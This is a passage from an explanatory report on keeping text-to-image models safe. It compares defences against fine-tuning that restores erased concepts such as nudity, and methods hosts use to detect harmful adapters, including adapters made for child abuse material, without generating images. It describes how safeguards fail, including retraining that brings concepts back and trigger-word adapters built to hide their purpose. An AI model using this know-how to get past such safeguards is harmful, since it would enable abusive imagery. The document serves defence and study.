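| Golf balls, UCE | Never erased, peak 95% | No improvement, peak 95% |

The Van Gogh result is the best of the four, but its peak of 28.6 percent is only just below the threshold. Aladawi and colleagues call this complete protection, but an artist probably wouldn't. The result also depended on the share of variation they chose in step 2. The style did not return with 50 or 70 percent, but it returned in stage 8 with 30 or 90 percent.

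A share of 90 percent worked best for golf balls. At 70 percent, the recommended share when a developer doesn't know what to choose, golf balls reappeared in stage 3. The table gives the best result for each concept, but a developer would have to pick the share before knowing how people will fine-tune the model.

The failure with UCE was predictable, since the method can only protect an erasure that worked. Its failure with the second version of ESD is more worrying, because that erasure had worked and no choice of share or lookalikes delayed the golf balls' return.

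Some models had kept their concept suppressed even without the extra training. Among these, the training lowered the peak for Van Gogh from 24 to 14 percent with UCE and from 19 to 14 percent with ESD applied only to cross-attention, but it raised the peak for golf balls from 20 to 25 percent with Receler.

Projected Gradient Unlearning takes only about six minutes and 12 gigabytes of graphics memory. But Aladawi and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one painter and one object, a golf ball. Their results don't show whether it would help with nudity, which takes many more visual forms than a golf ball.

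### Defences designed for deliberate retraining

Three other defences start from the assumption that somebody will try to bring the suppressed content back.

Meta-Unlearning, from Gao and colleagues, also simulates fine-tuning, but on pictures of the erased concept itself, and trains the model to stay bad at that concept afterwards. It also tries to make the model "self-destruct", meaning that fine-tuning that restores the concept damages related abilities and leaves a poor model. For example, restoring nudity after it has been erased is meant to make the model worse at drawing women.

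Sample pictures from Gao and colleagues suggest that harmful training triggers the mechanism and harmless training doesn't. Aladawi and colleagues object that the mechanism can't distinguish malicious adaptation from legitimate adaptation. The pictures address this objection only for clearly harmless images. Someone who trains a model on life drawings or classical statues might trigger the mechanism by accident, and Gao and colleagues don't report testing this.

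Aladawi and colleagues also compared Meta-Unlearning with their own method, using the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged. Meta-Unlearning prevented golf balls from returning throughout but let Van Gogh's style return in stage 7, with a peak of 35.2 percent. They conclude that their method suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison covers only one style and one object, and the two methods' peaks for Van Gogh were just either side of the threshold.

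In Li and colleagues' tests, 15.2 percent of a Meta-Unlearning model's images were sexual after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 6.9 percent for ResAlign and 13.2 percent for IMMA, an older defence that simulates somebody teaching the model an unwanted concept. To explain ResAlign's lead, Li and colleagues say that the other two methods assume a change to the model before fine-tuning shifts the fine-tuned model by exactly the same amount. That is doubtful for Meta-Unlearning, since Gao and colleagues describe calculating the effect through the simulated training. Li and colleagues also say that the other two methods simulate fine-tuning with fixed pictures and settings. This explanation is more convincing because it is supported by ResAlign's results with and without variety in the simulated fine-tuning.

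*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training, without simulating an attack. One keeps the model good at safe pictures. The other changes the cross-attention layers so that the model does badly on unwanted pictures and its internal signals for them look like random noise, which leaves later training less to build on.

GIFT was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images. When models were retrained on imitations of Van Gogh, the style returned within 100 steps in a model from which ESD had erased it. GIFT prevented its return until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model produced near-copies of its training pictures but still couldn't paint a new subject, such as a cat, in the style. IMMA blocked the style more completely, but it also damaged the model's ability to learn harmless things.

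GIFT handles one concept at a time and needs a representative set of unwanted images for each, which makes it impractical for a developer who wants to suppress everything from gore to child abuse material. For explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues show example images as retraining progresses but give no rates.

Pan and colleagues' method is meant to separate harmless and harmful pictures inside the model. If the two are far enough apart, the model has to learn to draw harmful pictures as a new task and can't simply build on what it learned from harmless ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, deliberate retraining left the share of inappropriate images at or slightly below its earlier level of 25 percent for one version of the method and 27 percent for the other. But the retraining lasted only 20 steps. Li and colleagues also found that both versions made ordinary pictures noticeably worse.

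The six defences make quite different assumptions about the person who adapts the model:

| Defence | Assumption about that person | Cost to the developer | Fine-tuning used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular LoRA | Puts the safety update back, or uses a host that does | Little, but must train safety as a LoRA | Harmless or mildly suggestive cartoons |
| ResAlign | Trains in ways broadly like the simulated ones | About an hour, up to 56 GB of memory | Harmless pictures, some sets mixed with sexual ones |
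| Projected Gradient Unlearning | Trains on other subjects, not the erased one | About 6 minutes, 12 GB | Pictures increasingly unlike the erased concept |
| Meta-Unlearning | May want the concept back, but not at the price of a damaged model | About 2 hours, over 40 GB | Harmless and harmful pictures |
| GIFT | Wants one known concept back | A separate run and a set of unwanted pictures for each concept | Pictures of the unwanted concept |
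| Pan and colleagues | Gives up after very little training | Worse ordinary pictures | Harmful pictures, briefly |

All six also assume that the person starts from the protected model, but older models without the defence are still available. The defences therefore do more to protect well-meaning users than to restrict anyone else.

### Does a model that resists harmless fine-tuning also resist misuse?

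It often doesn't. The clearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave the same models both kinds of fine-tuning. They applied four erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without Meta-Unlearning. (RECE, the one not yet described, repeats UCE's edit to catch other ways of reaching the concept.) The table gives the percentage of nude images before fine-tuning and after the longest run of each kind:

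| Safety training | Before | After harmless pictures | After harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD without cross-attention | 6.3 | 14.8 | 34.5 |
| The same with Meta-Unlearning | 0.0 | 4.2 | 26.1 |
| SDD | 1.4 | 18.3 | 54.2 |
| The same with Meta-Unlearning | 0.0 | 7.8 | 48.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 26.8 | 36.6 |
| The same with Meta-Unlearning | 1.4 | 4.2 | 25.4 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 7.8 | 22.5 |
| The same with Meta-Unlearning | 4.2 | 5.6 | 13.4 |

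With Meta-Unlearning, none of the models scored above 8 percent after harmless training. But the model with SDD reached almost 49 percent after harmful training, nearly as much as without the defence. A developer who had tested only harmless fine-tuning would have thought that model was safe. All the scores are multiples of 1/142, so each probably comes from 142 images. Differences of a few points could therefore be chance, but the gap between 8 and 49 percent is far too large for that.

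Li and colleagues tested a case in between, a training set with some sexual pictures among harmless ones. A user might collect such a set by accident, or mix in harmless pictures to hide what they are doing. The models became less safe as the share of sexual pictures grew. Once it reached a fifth, models protected by most of the earlier methods produced unsafe pictures nearly as often as the original model. ResAlign's rate was well below theirs at every share, but it also rose.

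Some researchers doubt that any defence can completely resist fine-tuning on harmful pictures. Personalisation works because diffusion models are good at learning something new from a few examples, and they can relearn an erased concept the same way. This is consistent with the filtering experiments, in which a model easily learned the missing cartoon creature. A defence that stopped all such learning would also block harmless personalisation, such as teaching the model what someone's dog looks like.

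In November 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reported that deliberate retraining quickly restored an erased art style in most of the models tested, but the style stayed largely erased in one.

A defence that resists misuse may still fail under harmless fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues designed their defence against malicious users, and it passed their short test. But in Li and colleagues' longer runs on DreamBench++, fine-tuning on harmless pictures nearly tripled the rate of sexual images for the noise version. The two teams used different prompts and amounts of training, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't substitute one kind of test for the other.

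Li and colleagues argue that partial protection is worthwhile because most people who adapt models mean no harm and a good defence makes misuse harder. The first reason is stronger. A hobbyist who trains ResAlign on pictures of a pet is unlikely to accidentally end up with a model that produces nudity. The added difficulty matters less when people can download a ready-made adapter, as they can for models trained on filtered data.

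## Can a host detect harmful adapters without generating images?

A host can probably detect many harmful adapters without generating images, but it would also flag a lot of harmless ones. In a test published in April 2026, a method called Gaussian probing found all 126 adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. It also wrongly flagged about 4 percent of harmless adapters for one base model and under 1 percent for two others. At a 4 percent error rate, someone at a site with 100,000 uploads would have to check thousands of harmless files.

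### Why can't a host just try each adapter?

The obvious way to test an adapter is to generate images with it, but doing this to check for child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and many other countries. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas and some other states make exceptions for testing, but these don't override stricter federal laws. Testers can use lawful content instead, as Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* suggests, but they then have to infer how the model would handle illegal content.

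Testing by hand would also be too slow, because people publish thousands of adapted models every month, according to Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Looking at abusive pictures all day can harm reviewers, too.

An adapter's labels are a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected the descriptions and file data of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting site. Only 21 percent had a detailed training record. Another 45 percent listed little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The level of detail depended mostly on the training software. Uploaders can also write false descriptions, as people did when they moved banned likeness adapters to Hugging Face under meaningless names.

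### Probing with random noise

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) introduces Gaussian probing. Its lead author, Suriyakumar, also led *Unstable Unlearning*, and this time worked with Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit. The method relies on the fact that an adapter changes how a model processes its input, even if the input is only noise:

1. The program adds the LoRA to its base model.
2. It fills a latent with random noise, as if to start a picture, but gives the model no prompt.
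3. It records the signals in chosen layers of the network at 30 points in the noise-removal process, and never produces a picture.
4. It repeats this with other samples of noise, usually several hundred, and averages the signals.
5. A simple classifier, trained on adapters with known contents, uses the averages to sort the adapter into a category, such as harmless or sexual.

The average is

(1/m) · Σ H(Δ, z_i)

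where Δ is the adapter, z_i is one of the m noise samples, and H stands for the recorded signals. Suppose that one signal measures 2, 3 and 4 on three noise samples in the base model, and 2.6, 3.5 and 4.7 once the adapter is added (these numbers are invented). The average rises from 3.0 to 3.6. With enough samples, the effect of the particular noise averages out, and the classifier can look for patterns in many such averages.

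Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested this on LoRAs they had trained themselves, 1,000 on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual ones, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 dev. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them as clues. It separated the two groups almost perfectly, but so did a classifier that read a compressed version of the adapters' raw weights. On LoRAs trained on image collections that were new to both classifiers, the one that read raw weights did better for two of the three base models.

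They still prefer Gaussian probing because of a further test, in which each classifier had to tell apart adapters trained on two different collections of harmless pictures. The raw-weights classifier could do this, so it was partly recognising the collection an adapter came from. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 dev, Gaussian probing did little better than chance on this test, so it probably separated harmless from sexual adapters by their content.

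The researchers tested the raw-weights classifier and Gaussian probing on about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, roughly half of them sexual. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.92, which is the chance of ranking a random sexual adapter above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. But the makers of the sexual adapters had typically used settings that produce larger weight changes, and the raw-weights classifier was relying on size. When the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, its score fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94.

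### Does it find adapters made for abuse?

For the most important test, organisations with legal authority to hold such files gave the researchers a way to test real abuse adapters without handling them. The classifier had to separate these from harmless and adult sexual adapters from Civitai:

| Base model | Abuse adapters | Found | Harmless adapters flagged as abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% |
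| SDXL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 | 74 | 4.2% |

The classifier also flagged 2 to 4 percent of the adult sexual adapters. Some of these flags may be correct, since the adapters' makers could have included abuse material in the training pictures without saying so. The higher error rate for FLUX.1 dev may come partly from using only four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other models.

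Zewe describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying abuse adapters. That figure is correct for the adapters tested, but it leaves out false alarms, and the samples were small. If the method missed 15 percent of abuse adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would still catch every one in a random sample of 18 about one time in twenty. The researchers, for good reason, did not disclose where the adapters came from, so outsiders can't tell whether they had many makers or only a few. Adapters from a single maker might be easier to recognise once the classifier had trained on some of them.

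### Reading the weights directly

Africa and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a cheaper method in July 2026 that doesn't run the model at all. A LoRA holds a correction BA for each layer that it changes. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits this correction into a sum of simple patterns, with the strongest first:

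BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v describes the input that triggers it, u describes what it adds to the layer's output, and σ is its strength. The method takes only u₁ from each layer and joins these into one long list of numbers, which a simple classifier takes as input.

Suppose a layer's correction is a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). An input of (1, 1) produces (9, 12), and an input of (2, 0) produces (6, 8). Both outputs are multiples of (3, 4), so u₁ is (3, 4) scaled to length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling every number in the matrix doubles the outputs but leaves u₁ unchanged, so this method avoids the errors that the size of the changes caused in the raw-weights classifier.

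Africa and colleagues used no harmful adapters. They trained 957 harmless LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and computer-generated faces of different ages. Age served as a lawful stand-in for the part of abuse material that involves children. They also ran their own version of Gaussian probing on the same adapters, which gives the AUROC scores in this table:

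| | Gaussian probing | Reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Graphics processor and the base model | Ordinary processor and the adapter file |
| Telling children, youths and adults apart | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Telling kinds of animal apart | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| Telling the seven subjects apart | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Real abuse adapters | Found 126 of 126 | Not tested |

The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded signals from one layer, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues had found they needed to combine signals from several. The two methods made partly different mistakes, and combining them raised the score for the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995.

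Reading the weights also worked on adapters designed to hide what they do. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters to show a person of a certain age only when the prompt contained a special word. The classifier still recognised the ones trained on children with an AUROC of 0.96. A false description would conceal this kind of adapter, and a tester who didn't know the word might pass it as harmless.

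A bigger problem is that a detector for children would also flag harmless adapters, such as a LoRA that a parent had trained on family photographs. Africa and colleagues' age detector made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and scenery. But to find abuse adapters, a host would have to combine the age signal with a signal for sexual content, and Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee that the method would recognise the combination.

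### How many harmless adapters would a host flag?

Suppose a host receives 100,000 uploads, 100 of which are abuse adapters, and its detector finds all 100. The share of abuse adapters is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The first row below uses the error rate for FLUX.1 dev. The second uses 1 percent, slightly worse than the results for the other two base models, and the third shows how low the rate would have to be for half of the flags to be right:

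| Error rate on harmless adapters | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

The last column shows the detector's precision. It is low in the first two rows because harmless uploads outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one. Precision is much higher in the published test, where abuse adapters made up a far larger share of the sample.

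A host that deleted every file its detector flagged would therefore delete mostly harmless work. It could instead withhold flagged files until someone reviewed them. At the FLUX.1 dev rate, that would mean reviewing about 4,300 files instead of 100,000, which a large company could manage but a small volunteer site probably couldn't.

Requiring two detectors to agree would shorten the list. If each had an error rate of 4.21 percent and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about 177 harmless adapters. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the number would be higher. The host would also miss any abuse adapter that only one detector caught.

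### What can a host do with a flag?

The reviewer can't generate a picture to check whether the adapter is harmful, for the same legal reason that the host needs a detector. They can read the description, check the uploader's other files and look at any sample pictures, but the uploader supplied all of these.

The UK is creating a legal way to go further. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says that ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. A Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), adds that they can permit organisations to possess image generators made for abuse in order to test them. A host could then pass a suspicious adapter to one of these organisations.

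The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply such a generator. The offence was not yet in force when the Act became law in April. It won't apply to a host that stores a user's file without knowing what it is and promptly removes it once it knows.

This could discourage hosts from looking for harmful adapters, because a host with no detector can more easily say that it didn't know about them. A detector gives the host a list of suspicious files, and it is unclear whether a flag that is wrong nine times out of ten counts as knowledge. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by setting how long a host may take to review a flagged file.

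### What would these detectors miss?

Both methods estimate an adapter's training data, which doesn't always show what the adapted model can produce. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on Pokémon, the models produced more nudity. A detector would correctly label such an adapter's training data as cartoons and let the adapter through. To catch this, a host would have to test the base model and adapter together, which it can lawfully do for adult nudity but not for abuse material.

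Detectors may also miss harm that comes from combining adapters. People often merge several adapters into one file or load several at once, and two harmless adapters could together allow something that neither does alone. Africa and colleagues trained each of their adapters on a single concept and warn that combined ones may be harder to classify. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector, but withheld the details.

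Neither team tested adapters for violence, hateful images or political fakes. For these categories, a host first has to decide what it forbids. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that without clear policies and human oversight, such automatic filtering could drift towards censorship. Neither an adapter's weights nor a finished picture can show whether the person depicted consented.

The published tests also cover only LoRAs. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether probing could find harmful abilities in a complete base model, which has no separate adapter to examine.

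A host can screen only what people upload to it. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders exchange adapters in closed groups and over encrypted networks, and run them offline. Police could still use the same screening methods on a seized computer. Reading the weights would suit that work well because it needs neither a description of the file nor a graphics processor.
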